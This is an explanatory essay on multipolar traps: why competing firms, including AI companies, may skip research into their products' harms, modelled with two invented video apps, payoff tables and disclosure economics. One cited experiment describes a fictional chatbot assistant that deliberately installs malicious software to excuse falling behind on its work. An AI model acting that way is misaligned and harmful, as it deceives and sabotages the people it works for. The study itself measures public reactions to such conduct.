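# Multipolar traps in technology competition: why firms that skip harm research can outcompete those that do it

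## What a multipolar trap is, and what counts as harm research

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each do what benefits them individually and all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Fishing fleets that empty a shared sea are in one, and so are countries that arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. Technology companies can drop many restraints in this way, including harm research, which is work to find out what damage a company's product does to users or to society. If doing this research puts a company behind rivals that don't, the companies that know least about their own products may grow, and the rest have a reason to skip the research too.

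Alder and Birch are two invented video apps that compete for the same teenagers, and each has built a feature that starts the next clip automatically. Alder delays its release for three months while its psychologists test the feature on a sample of users and ask about sleep and mood. Birch releases its version at once and gains users during those months, some of them from Alder. Alder's psychologists then report that teenagers with the feature sleep half an hour less. Alder now has a late product and findings that could embarrass it. Birch's feature has the same effect on teenagers, but Birch has gained users and has no record of the harm because it didn't study it.

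In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Suppose Alder's managers think that if Birch runs a study, Alder would do better to skip its own and ship first, and that if Birch skips, Alder should skip too so as not to fall behind. Then skipping is Alder's dominant strategy, and by the same reasoning it is Birch's. Both apps skipping is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

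An equilibrium alone isn't a trap. Two shops that both open on Saturdays may be in equilibrium and content. Alder and Birch are in a trap only if both would have done better had both done the research. That could be the case if parents and courts learn about the lost sleep a few years later anyway, and every video app then faces lawsuits, distrust and a hastily written law. Such a game is called a prisoner's dilemma: defecting is each player's dominant strategy, but mutual defection is worse for all than mutual cooperation. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

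In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The apps earn money from the extra viewing, while the students who watch are tired at school. Birch also imposes a cost on Alder, because parents who read about Birch in the newspaper may delete both apps. Alder's study, if it gets out, benefits Birch, which can read it for free.

### Where the term comes from

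The term "multipolar" came into this discussion through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had earlier written about its opposite, the "singleton." In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used that word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. One reason to want a good type of singleton, according to the abstract of the journal version (Bostrom, 2006), is that it could solve coordination problems that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called a world where no single agent takes over "multipolar," which described the number of powers and did not imply that they were stuck.

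Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published the essay "Meditations on Moloch" on July 30, 2014. It draws throughout on Bostrom's book, which came out the same summer. Alexander seems to have coined the phrase "multipolar trap", since he credits Bostrom with several ideas in the essay but not with the phrase. One of those ideas is a passing remark about a dystopia without a dictator, which everybody hates, including its leaders, but nobody can end. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Nobody likes the arrangement, but it continues because everyone is afraid to be the first to stop.

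That country is in a Nash equilibrium, but shocking oneself is not a dominant strategy. A citizen who knew that the neighbours had given up enforcing the rules would stop immediately. Alder is in a worse position because it would gain by skipping its own study even if it were certain that Birch was running one. The citizens therefore need only a believable signal that everyone will stop on the same day, while the two apps need someone to make skipping less advantageous.

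Alexander's fourteen examples, which include sweatshops, arms races, cancer cells and the US Congress, don't all have the same mathematical form, but in each there is competition for one thing, and some competitor finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed thing is gone. Alder and Birch compete for teenagers' time, and the thing sacrificed is knowledge of what the product does to teenagers.

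He also distinguished fierce competition from slack competition, a distinction that people who borrow the term tend to forget. In his fierce cases, whoever keeps the old value doesn't survive, like a colony of rats that keeps making art while its neighbours spend every hour looking for food. In the slack cases, everyone survives but no one improves. His example is science, where researchers could all adopt better statistics together, but none gains by going first. Large technology companies with wide profit margins look more like the slack kind. Such a company could pay its psychologists for decades. It would do slightly better each quarter without them, but determined managers can resist that pressure for some time.

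Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which took it from the biblical god to whom people sacrificed children. Others have since adopted the name. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the "Moloch" in the title of a 2025 AI paper by El and Zou to Alexander, whom their bibliography cites. In *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, Liv Boeree used "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" interchangeably and described the trap as a threat to safe AI development.

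Daniel Schmachtenberger, a speaker and writer on risks to civilization, gave the term a broader definition. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he used it as a general name for tragedies of the commons, arms races and races to the bottom. In each, a move harms the whole over the long term but is so profitable in the short term that rivals must copy it or lose. He said the market doesn't correct this because customers still buy the product and employees still turn up for work. Rutt remarked that this sounded like a slight generalization of existing game theory, which seems fair, but Schmachtenberger also changed who has to lose. Alexander's competitors end up worse off themselves, whereas Schmachtenberger's test is harm to "the whole", which includes rivers, forests and people who never joined the competition, so an industry could cause such harm for a century and still prosper.

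The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, applied the term to social media. The notes to its podcast episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) introduce Schmachtenberger as Harris's friend and mentor. The notes to its *How might a long-term stock market transform tech?* (2022) define multipolar traps as cases where individuals have an incentive to do what benefits them in the short term but hurts the group in the long term. The notes give the example of TikTok introducing a more addictive feature, which Facebook and Twitter then have to mimic to keep up.

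A company's incentives are evidence of a multipolar trap only when they come from what a competitor did, as Facebook's do in the TikTok example. Many complaints about technology companies describe other incentives. In *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, Harris told a US Senate committee that he had failed to change Google from inside because companies don't have the right incentive to change, and that only outside pressure could create the conditions for it. Schmachtenberger told the Future Thinkers podcast that Facebook, which sells advertising, tests what keeps each user on the site, including pictures of friends having fun without them. Both men may well be right, but they describe one company and its revenue, and a monopolist would have the same incentives.

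### Harm research and mitigation

Alder's sleep survey is harm research. Switching the feature off after ten at night would be mitigation, which means changing a product or its use to reduce a harm. Likewise, testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is harm research, and training it to send people to a doctor is mitigation. Companies can do either without the other. Alder might run its survey and not act on the results, or Birch might copy the ten o'clock cutoff without asking any teenagers about their sleep.

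Not every study of users counts as harm research. The tests that Schmachtenberger attributed to Facebook measure what holds people's attention. A company could use much the same data and statisticians to study how holding people's attention harms them, and only that study would be harm research. So a platform that runs attention tests all day but does no harm research can hardly claim that it lacks the means.

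A company has different reasons for and against mitigation and harm research, though people often group both under "safety". Mitigation produces a feature, such as a bedtime cutoff, that parents can see and Alder can advertise. If the cutoff reduces viewing hours too much, Alder can remove it. Harm research produces knowledge, which Alder cannot take back. An employee can leak the findings, as one at Meta did in 2021, and a lawyer for injured users can demand them in court. Birch can use them to fix its own app without paying for the research, or to tell parents that Alder's own psychologists are worried. The survey itself may cost very little, and most of the damage to Alder comes later, from what other people do with the results.

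Schmachtenberger told Rutt that competitors treat true information as an asset, so they withhold it, and some also mislead their rivals. He had trade secrets and intelligence agencies in mind, but a finding of harm can also be an asset if it shows Alder which features to avoid. It can become a liability if someone outside the company reads it. Either way, Alder has a reason to keep quiet, which makes good research hard to reward because parents can't tell which app studies its effects.

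Alexander gives a closely matching example, although he wasn't writing about research. Coffee growers compete partly by pleasing their customers, which gives them a reason to make coffee that tastes good. Then they discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill. The customers don't know and the government hasn't yet acted, so competition favours the growers who spray. Alexander's growers know the pesticide is harmful, but the growers who prosper could also be ones who never had it tested.

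### Three tests for a trap

Whether companies that skip harm research are in a multipolar trap depends on three conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. Each firm gains by skipping harm research, given what its rivals do. This gain is the temptation.
2. Every firm prefers the outcome in which all of them study to the outcome in which none does.
3. The firms cannot bind one another to do the research.

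The temptation need not be money alone, since a payoff in game theory includes whatever the player cares about. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, objects that he seems to assume completely selfish players, and that his gloomy conclusions weaken if people are, say, 95 percent selfish. This is a strong objection for mitigation. A manager who cares only slightly about users may well switch off a feature if they know it deprives a million teenagers of half an hour of sleep. The objection is weaker for harm research, because before anyone has done the study the manager doesn't know whether there is a harm or how large it is, so a slight concern for users gives them little reason to act.

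Another criticism is that the competitive reasoning is itself a habit. Sonja Amadae, a professor, argued in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026) that the logic of "if I don't, they will" is a human invention which people can unlearn by daring to trust one another. According to the Center's *The World That Game Theory Built*, she thinks we have become prisoners of reason. Trust would free Alexander's country of electric shocks, where each citizen complies only out of fear of the others. It would not be enough for Alder and Birch as long as skipping harm research is the dominant strategy, because Alder gains by not running an honest study even if it trusts Birch to run one.

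A firm doesn't have to be kind, either, to prefer that every firm study harm. It can prefer this for commercial reasons, because undetected harm later causes a loss that every firm in the industry shares. Even a thoroughly selfish company can be in a trap if it expects to be around when that loss comes. But suppose the owners of a small studio plan to sell their app within the year and don't care what happens to it or its users afterwards. They skip harm research, and they would keep skipping it even if every rival offered to start tomorrow. The shared loss won't affect them, so they don't prefer the outcome in which every firm does the research. They aren't in a trap, and saying they are would excuse their conduct.

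Alder and Birch would struggle to bind each other to do harm research because research is easy to fake. Birch could promise a study, survey forty users and truthfully report that it found no clear effect, because forty people are too few to show one. Alder could not tell this from an honest result without inspecting the work, and could not punish Birch without a contract that a court would enforce. Alexander and Rutt both solve the prisoner's dilemma with a mob boss who kills whoever defects. Alder and Birch would escape the trap if they could hire a milder enforcer, such as a joint institute with access to both companies' data and the power to fine them.

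An industry that gains as a whole from ignorance is not in a multipolar trap, however much harm it does, though it is the case that looks most like one from outside. Imagine five betting apps that earn most of their money from addicted gamblers, in a country where the gamblers can't sue and the government isn't interested. Each app gains by not studying addiction, but all five also gain when none of them studies it, because a solid finding by any one would scare away customers from them all. So they don't prefer the outcome in which everyone does the research, as firms in a trap would. A proposed rule requiring every competitor to do the research at once would distinguish them from Alder and Birch, who have reason to welcome such a rule if somebody enforces it, while the betting apps would pay lobbyists to stop it.

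## The payoffs that make skipping the best choice

Whether Alder and Birch are in a trap depends on three amounts: what a study costs in money, staff and delay (*k*), how much business an app takes from its rival by skipping it (*s*), and how much each skipped study later costs every firm in the industry (*b*). Suppose each app would earn $10 million a year before any of these apply, and that, in millions of dollars, *k* = 2, *s* = 3 and *b* = 1.5. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

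If both apps run the study, each earns 10 − 2 = 8. If both skip it, the business they take from each other cancels out, but each bears the loss from two skipped studies, so each earns 10 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7. If only Birch skips, it earns 10 + 3 − 1.5 = 11.5. Alder pays for its study, loses business to Birch and bears the loss from Birch's skipped study, so it earns 10 − 2 − 3 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the table, Alder's profit comes first in each pair.

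| | Birch studies | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder studies | 8, 8 | 3.5, 11.5 |
| Alder skips | 11.5, 3.5 | 7, 7 |

When Birch studies, Alder earns 11.5 by skipping and 8 by studying. When Birch skips, Alder earns 7 by skipping and 3.5 by studying. Alder therefore gains 3.5 by skipping, whatever Birch does. This gain is the temptation, *k* + *s* − *b*, which is the cost of the study Alder avoids plus the business it wins, minus its own 1.5 share of the damage. So both firms skip and earn 7 each, though they would have earned 8 each if both had studied.

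The table includes the teenagers' lost sleep only to the extent that it eventually costs the apps money. It also assumes that an app that finds a harm then reduces it cheaply. If nobody acts on a study, the app spends just as much on it but prevents no harm.

### Where the three amounts come from

For an AI company, *k* can be large. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts data collection, system testing and research into social effects among the costs of developing AI responsibly, and says a company might never earn them back through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Delay adds to both *k* and *s*. If Alder releases its new feature three months late, the revenue it would lose even without rivals is part of *k*, and the users who leave for Birch are part of *s*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that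 holds back an AI model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Findings that reach a newspaper or a courtroom can also increase *s* by driving users away.

The shared loss is harder to observe, because it exists only if people blame a whole industry for what one company did. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers of the malicious version thought worse of the assistant and of chatbots or human assistants as a group. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the group was AIs or humans in general. The malicious AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but the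 malicious human no longer lowered their opinion of humans.

This is decent evidence that *b* is above zero for AI companies. It doesn't show how far above, because the participants rated an invented story and didn't have to decide whether to cancel a subscription.

### When skipping is a trap

The same reasoning works for any number of firms, *n*. Rivals that skip take business from Alder and add to its losses whether or not it skips too. If Alder skips, it saves *k* and gains *s* but bears another *b*. The temptation is therefore *k* + *s* − *b* however many rivals skip, and skipping is the dominant strategy as long as *b* is smaller than *k* + *s*.

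When everyone studies, each firm earns 10 − *k*. When everyone skips, the gains in business cancel out again and each firm earns 10 − *nb*. The firms all prefer the outcome in which everyone studies if *nb* is larger than *k*, or in other words if *b* is larger than *k*/*n*. Skipping is a trap when both conditions hold:

*k*/*n* < *b* < *k* + *s*

For the two apps, *b* has to lie between 1 and 5, and 1.5 does.

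The psychologist Robyn Dawes used the same two conditions to define a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) illustrates it with a game in which three people each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but all three players, including the holder, are then fined $1 each. Each player gets $1 more by holding up red, whatever the others do, but if all three do so they get nothing, while three blue chips would earn them $1 each.

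Dawes's game has the same form as the apps' game with *k* = 2, *b* = 1 and *s* = 0, so a trap can exist even when no firm takes a rival's customers. If Alder and Birch had separate markets but a shared reputation, the temptation to skip would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and both would still skip. Competing for the same teenagers raises the temptation to 3.5.

If *b* is below *k*/*n*, all the firms are better off if none of them studies harm. A firm that skips its study saves *k* but costs the industry *nb* in total, because each of the *n* firms bears *b*. With *b* = 0.8, two skipped studies cost each app 1.6, less than the 2 that a study costs. Each app therefore earns 8.4 when both skip and 8 when both study. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The five betting apps that make their money from addicted gamblers are in this position.

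The users of such an industry may be suffering badly, since *b* counts only the harm that comes back to the firms. This is an ordinary externality, not a trap among firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many harms from AI as externalities that fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in research and other work to reduce them. One of its examples is sexual imagery that people make with AI without the consent of the person shown, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. Firms can also be in a trap that benefits the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which leaves every seller worse off but gives customers lower prices.

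If *b* is above *k* + *s*, each firm studies without being made to, because its own share of the damage from skipping is larger than everything it would gain. With *b* = 6, Alder earns 8 by studying and 7 by skipping if Birch studies. If Birch skips, Alder loses 1 by studying and 2 by skipping. An industry could be in this position if a single scandal would ruin every company in it, including the one that caused it. Fines and subsidies can have the same effect on behaviour by making skipping less profitable or studying cheaper.

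Nobody knows *b* until somebody has done some harm research. Alder's managers might guess 0.8 when the true figure is 1.5. They would then believe that the industry was better off without the research, and might lobby against a common rule, one that binds every competitor at once, even though the rule would raise Alder's profits from 7 to 8. Askell and colleagues make the related point that AI companies may invest too little in reducing risk because they are overconfident that their systems are safe.

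### What more firms do

Adding firms makes the temptation stronger if the total shared loss stays the same. Suppose each firm always loses 3 when everyone skips, so each skipper's share of that loss, *b*, is 3/*n*. With two firms, *b* is 1.5 and the temptation is 3.5. With five firms, *b* is 0.6 and the temptation is 4.4. As the number of firms grows, the temptation approaches 5, because each firm's own study barely reduces the loss it bears. For any number of firms, each would earn 8 if they all studied and 7 if they all skipped.

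A monopolist with the same figures would do the research. It has no rival to take business from, and it bears the whole loss of 3 itself, which is more than the 2 a study costs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same pattern in the public goods game, a common economics experiment. Each player can keep a sum of money or put it into a pot, which the organiser multiplies and divides evenly among the players. As the group grows, each contributor gets back a smaller share of what their contribution produces but still gives up the same amount, so keeping the money becomes more attractive.

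The result depends on holding the total loss fixed. If each new firm that skipped instead did another 1.5 of damage to every firm, the temptation would stay at 3.5, but five skippers would lower each firm's payoff by 7.5, to 2.5. A fixed total fits an industry that faces one wave of public anger, about the same size whether five companies or fifty caused it, while a total that grows with the number of skippers fits an industry where every new product can cause a separate scandal. Under either assumption, adding firms doesn't make any of them more willing to study harm.

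### Free riding on findings

In the example so far, Alder's study prevents only the harm that Alder's own product would do, but many findings also apply to other companies' products. If Alder learns that its code sometimes ignores a parent's bedtime setting, Birch gains little. But if Alder learns that automatic playback costs teenagers half an hour of sleep, the finding applies to every app with that feature. Birch can then use the finding without having paid for it, which economists call free riding.

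Suppose Alder publishes the finding, both apps change the feature, and the shared loss disappears. Birch, which skipped the study, now earns 10 + 3 = 13, while Alder earns 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. Birch's temptation to skip rises from 3.5 to 5 because Alder's study removes the damage Birch would otherwise have shared. If Birch was going to skip anyway, Alder's temptation falls to 2, since its study now prevents the whole loss, but Alder still earns more by skipping.

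Without competition for users (*s* = 0), free riding alone would produce a different game. Alder would earn 8 by doing the only study, 7 if nobody did one, and 10 if Birch did it instead. Alder would therefore rather do the study than have nobody do it, but would prefer that Birch do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a volunteer's dilemma. Somebody may well volunteer in a small, close group, but perhaps nobody will in a larger one whose members can't predict each other.

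The best outcome for both apps would be to share the cost of one study. Each would pay 1 and keep 9, more than the 8 they earn when each runs its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, argues more generally that companies probably do too little safety research because it tends to have large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. This applies most strongly to exploratory research, which includes the broad studies of a type of product that rivals would find most useful.

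Free riding also weakens the pressure to hurry, at least a little. Askell and colleagues list being able to use a front-runner's research as one advantage of entering a market late. If Birch can wait for Alder's findings and then release a better feature, being first is worth less and *s* is smaller. Askell and colleagues don't claim to know whether being first is an advantage in AI, and their analysis covers the cases where it is.

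Companies can also learn about a rival from the findings it publishes. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this for AI laboratories. One laboratory has evidence that its system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish that evidence. A warning lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by patching software, and so reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. But advanced systems produce such evidence more often, so the rival infers that the first laboratory may be ahead, and it may speed up its own work to catch up. Laboratories that really are ahead have the most to lose from this, and they keep silent more often.

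In Ding's model, a laboratory has already done the research and only decides whether to publish it. A company that expects to keep its findings secret has less reason to pay for the research, though it could still use the findings to fix its own product. But in the model, as long as preventing the accident is the laboratory's only reward for publishing, the warnings it chooses to publish lower the expected risk of an accident, even though some of them make the rival speed up.

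### Repeated play and hidden research

Alder and Birch compete every year, so each can punish the other for skipping. Suppose each studies as long as the other does, but skips every year after the other first skips, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Birch can still skip and gain 3.5 in the first year, but it will earn 7 instead of 8 in every later year.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much Birch cares about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar of profit next year. Write T for the 11.5 that a lone skipper earns, R for the 8 that each earns when both study, and P for the 7 that each earns when both skip. Studying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Skipping is worth T now and P in every later year, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Studying is at least as good when

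δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.78

This threshold isn't very demanding, since a company at it would discount the future at about 29 percent a year. A company that discounts at 10 percent has a δ of 0.91 and would keep studying harms. Owners who plan to sell their studio within the year have a δ close to zero, so threats about later years won't change their decision.

The calculation assumes that Alder notices in time to respond the following year. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, worked out what happens when the response comes later. They studied companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, but the same mathematics applies here. If a cheat gains for four periods before anyone reacts, the threshold rises to its fourth root. For Alder and Birch, it rises from 0.78 to about 0.94, which corresponds to discounting at 6.5 percent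 a year, so the company that discounts at 10 percent would now skip the research.

Four years may be optimistic, because Alder can't tell from using Birch's app whether Birch has studied its effects. Alder could treat a loss of its own users as a sign that Birch has skipped the research, but Birch might just have better videos. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a similar problem for sellers who can't see each other's prices and can't tell a cheating rival from a bad month. In their example, the best such sellers can do is punish for a limited time whenever sales collapse, so they sometimes punish a rival who did nothing wrong. Alder and Birch would likewise sometimes have to stop their harm research because of ordinary bad luck.

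Ivaldi and colleagues also found that cooperation on prices is harder to maintain when new firms can enter easily and when an innovation could give one firm a large advantage. Both reduce the future profits a firm risks losing if it cheats. Young technology industries often have both features.

Punishment works even less well with more than two firms. Dawes thought the repeated two-player game was a poor guide to most social dilemmas. In a pair, all the harm from defecting falls on one other player, who knows who did it and can retaliate. In a larger group, the harm is spread out, the defector may stay anonymous, and nobody can punish one member alone. If Alder stopped its research to punish Birch, three careful competitors and Alder's own users would suffer too.

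In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar result for a different restraint, limiting how fast two firms develop a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. In one version of their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because new systems stay internal until release. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace however short the delay, and if it is high enough, they can however long the delay. At risk levels in between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. The model doesn't include harm research, but harm research is at least as easy to hide as an unreleased system.

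### When assurance is enough

Some situations look like the apps' game but are much easier to solve. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if the other won't, so hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, and neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so each only needs to be sure that the other will cooperate.

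The apps would be in a stag hunt if one scandal did all the damage. Suppose that one skipped study lowers each app's payoff by 6, and a second lowers it no further. If both apps study, each still earns 8, while an app that skips alone now earns 10 + 3 − 6 = 7. Alder will therefore study if it knows that Birch is studying. But if Birch skips, Alder earns 4 by skipping too and loses 1 by studying, so it will skip if it expects Birch to.

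Assurance may still be hard to get. With these figures, Alder should study only if it thinks the chance that Birch will study is more than five in six, because Alder loses 5 if its trust is misplaced and gains only 1 if it isn't. A vague promise at an industry conference probably wouldn't be enough, though an inspection might be. Askell and colleagues point out that any change in payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

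Repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Suppose Alder and Birch are patient and can see each other's research soon enough. Alder then does best to study if Birch is following the grim trigger, which means studying until Alder skips and then skipping every year after that. If Birch is going to skip every year regardless, Alder does best to skip too. Alder therefore has to find out which strategy Birch is following.

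## Why it can pay a firm not to know

In the payoffs above, a study costs Alder $2 million and loses it some users, but a bad result can do more harm than that. Lawyers can use it as evidence that Alder knew about the harm and carried on, as lawyers suing Meta have done with its internal research, and the law may require Alder to publish it. A company that never ran the study has no result to publish or hand over. Economists use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding knowledge because of the consequences of having it.

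### A model of firms that choose whether to know

The law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this choice. Their model has many firms, each selling a different product. Every product does some harm, *h*, to the people who buy it, measured in money. At the start nobody knows *h* for any particular product, but firms and customers all know how likely each value is. Events then run in this order:

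1. Each firm decides whether to pay a research cost, *k*, to learn its own *h*. The cost differs from firm to firm.
2. A firm that has learned *h* publishes it. Under mandatory disclosure it has no choice, while under voluntary disclosure it may keep quiet.
3. The firm sets its price.
4. Customers work out how much harm to expect, from the published result or from the firm's silence. They buy if the product is worth at least its price plus the expected harm.

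Suppose Alder has no rival and sells a yearly subscription to a million potential customers. The app is worth anything from $0 to $20 to them, spread evenly, and an extra subscriber costs Alder nothing. Automatic playback does each subscriber either no harm or $10 of harm, with equal chance. If customers expect harm *h* and the price is *p*, the share who subscribe is (20 − *h* − *p*)/20. Alder's best price is then (20 − *h*)/2, and its profit in millions of dollars is

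π(*h*) = (20 − *h*)²/80

| Harm customers expect | Best price | Share who subscribe | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00 | 50% | 5.00 |
| $5 | $7.50 | 37.5% | 2.81 |
| $10 | $5.00 | 25% | 1.25 |

Under mandatory disclosure, customers know that a silent firm has no result, so they expect the average harm of $5. Alder therefore earns $2.81 million without a study. With one, it earns $5 million half the time and $1.25 million half the time, an average of $3.125 million. The study is worth the difference, about $310,000, so Alder would accept a free one but wouldn't pay $1 million for it. In general, a study is worth the average of π(*h*) minus π at the average *h*. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always above zero in their model, because a firm that knows the harm can adjust its price to it.

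Under voluntary disclosure, Alder publishes the result if it finds no harm, and earns $5 million. If it finds harm of $10, it stays silent and earns the same as if it had never done the study. The study is therefore worth half the difference between $5 million and a silent firm's profit. If customers infer nothing from silence and still expect $5 of harm, that is (5 − 2.81)/2, or $1.09 million. If they assume the worst of every silent firm, it is (5 − 1.25)/2, or $1.875 million. Both exceed the study's cost of $1 million, so Alder does the research only if it may stay silent about the result.

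This finding complicates the case for requiring companies to publish what they know. Polinsky and Shavell note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies testing a new drug to report any animal result that suggests a significant risk to people. If a company is free not to test, the same duty can lead it to skip testing so that it has nothing to report.

### What customers learn from silence

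Polinsky and Shavell contrast their model with a 1981 model by the economist Sanford Grossman, in which a seller's silence reveals that its product is poor. Every seller in Grossman's model knows the quality of its product, and customers know that it knows. Customers assume that a silent seller's product is average among those of the silent sellers, so the silent seller with the best product always gains by disclosing its quality. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the seller with the worst product is silent.

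In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers can't conclude that a silent firm is hiding harm, because some silent firms don't know. Suppose a study costs half the firms $1 million and the other half $3 million. Only the firms with cheaper studies do the research, and half of those find $10 of harm and hide it. So for every two silent firms that did no study, one did a study and found harm. Customers who understand this expect harm of (5 + 5 + 10)/3, or $6.67, from a silent firm, which then earns $2.22 million. A study has an even chance of finding no harm, which would raise the firm's earnings to $5 million, so the study is worth (5 − 2.22)/2, or $1.39 million. That is more than the cheaper study costs and less than the expensive one does, so each kind of firm is making its more profitable choice.

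A firm that hides $10 of harm earns 2.22 instead of the 1.25 it would earn if customers knew. This lowers the earnings of honestly ignorant firms from 2.81 to 2.22. Those firms would like to prove that they never ran a study, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor can certify what a company doesn't know. Polinsky and Shavell admit that this assumption is in tension with mandatory disclosure, which works only if the government can find out what a company does know. They answer that a government can demand documents and question people under oath.

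With these figures, firms would be better off under mandatory disclosure. No firm would study harm or be under suspicion, and each would earn 2.81. Under voluntary disclosure, firms with expensive studies earn 2.22, and those with cheap ones average 2.61 after paying for the research. An industry that supports a disclosure law with no testing requirement may therefore be supporting a law that keeps every firm ignorant of harm.

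Which rule is better for society depends on the costs. Mandatory disclosure gives customers every result that exists and spares ignorant firms from undeserved suspicion, while voluntary disclosure produces more results. Social value here is what customers gain from the product, less the harm and the costs of research. With the firms just described, it is about 4.22 per firm under mandatory disclosure and 3.88 under voluntary disclosure. But if a study costs every firm only $400,000, mandatory disclosure still stops all research, since 0.4 is more than 0.31, and again yields 4.22. Voluntary disclosure then leads every firm to study, so customers can infer what a silent firm found, as in Grossman's model, and the total is 4.29. Polinsky and Shavell also give examples in which each rule is better, and say they found no simple condition that separates them.

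Those sums leave out mitigation, because a firm in the model can't change its product after learning *h*. If Alder could use its findings to remove the harm at almost no cost, it would earn close to 5 whatever the study found. Knowing would then be worth nearly 2.19 even under mandatory disclosure, which is more than enough to justify paying $1 million for the study. Ignorance is most profitable when the harm is expensive to remove, as it would be if automatic playback is also what keeps teenagers watching.

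### Customers who suspect nothing

Customers in the example know that there is an even chance of harm, but people who download a new kind of app may not have thought about the risk. If they expect no harm, Alder earns 5 by staying silent, as much as it could earn with proof of safety. A study is then worth nothing to Alder under voluntary disclosure. Under mandatory disclosure, a study lowers its average profit from 5 to 3.125, so Alder would turn down even a free one. Suspicious customers give companies a reason to do research, because a clean result is worth more when customers think worse of silent firms.

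A private hunch can have the same effect. Suppose customers still put the chance of harm at 50 percent, but Alder's engineers put it at 80 percent. Under mandatory disclosure, Alder would make an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25, or 2, if it did a study and 2.81 if it didn't. Polinsky and Shavell leave hunches out of their main model, but they point out that if firms had them, customers would come to treat the lack of a study as a bad sign, which would make ignorance less profitable. That requires customers to think about companies' motives, and few people do so before installing a free app.

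Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* shows another way customers might work out what a firm doesn't disclose. In its model, the firm already knows how safe its product is, and a safer product costs a different amount to supply. A firm with a safe product can then set a price that a firm with a dangerous one wouldn't find profitable to copy, so customers can infer safety from the price. The paper also finds that firms have less incentive to disclose when a few customers always assume every product is safe. Neither result is very encouraging for social media, where the usual price is zero and many users are trusting.

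### Negligence and strict liability

So far the customers have borne all the harm, but courts can shift it to the firm. A negligence rule makes a firm pay for harm only if it took too little care, while strict liability makes it pay regardless.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, negligence liability changes nothing important. Firms take the care that courts require, so they owe no damages, and customers bear whatever harm remains. Customers therefore still worry about firms that disclose nothing, and firms still gain by hiding bad results.

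Strict liability makes the disclosure rule irrelevant. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how much harm the app does, so publishing the research doesn't change demand. Alder pays for the harm instead. If it knows that each subscriber will cost it $10 in damages, it charges $15, sells to a quarter of its potential customers and earns $1.25 per potential customer, the same as when customers knew about the harm and bore it themselves. Knowing is worth $0.31 per potential customer to Alder whether or not it has to publish. If customers could protect themselves, for instance by putting their phones away at ten, Alder would want to warn them, because their precautions would reduce the damages it pays.

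But 0.31 is a small reward. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, for demand like Alder's, a firm gains only half of what the information is worth to society, measured as if the product sold at cost. Alder would therefore refuse to pay $500,000 for a study worth $625,000 to society, even though the study would be worth doing. Daughety and Reinganum also question the assumption that injured customers are fully compensated. These customers have legal bills and may fail to prove what caused the injury, so they bear some of the loss and still have reason to care about safety.

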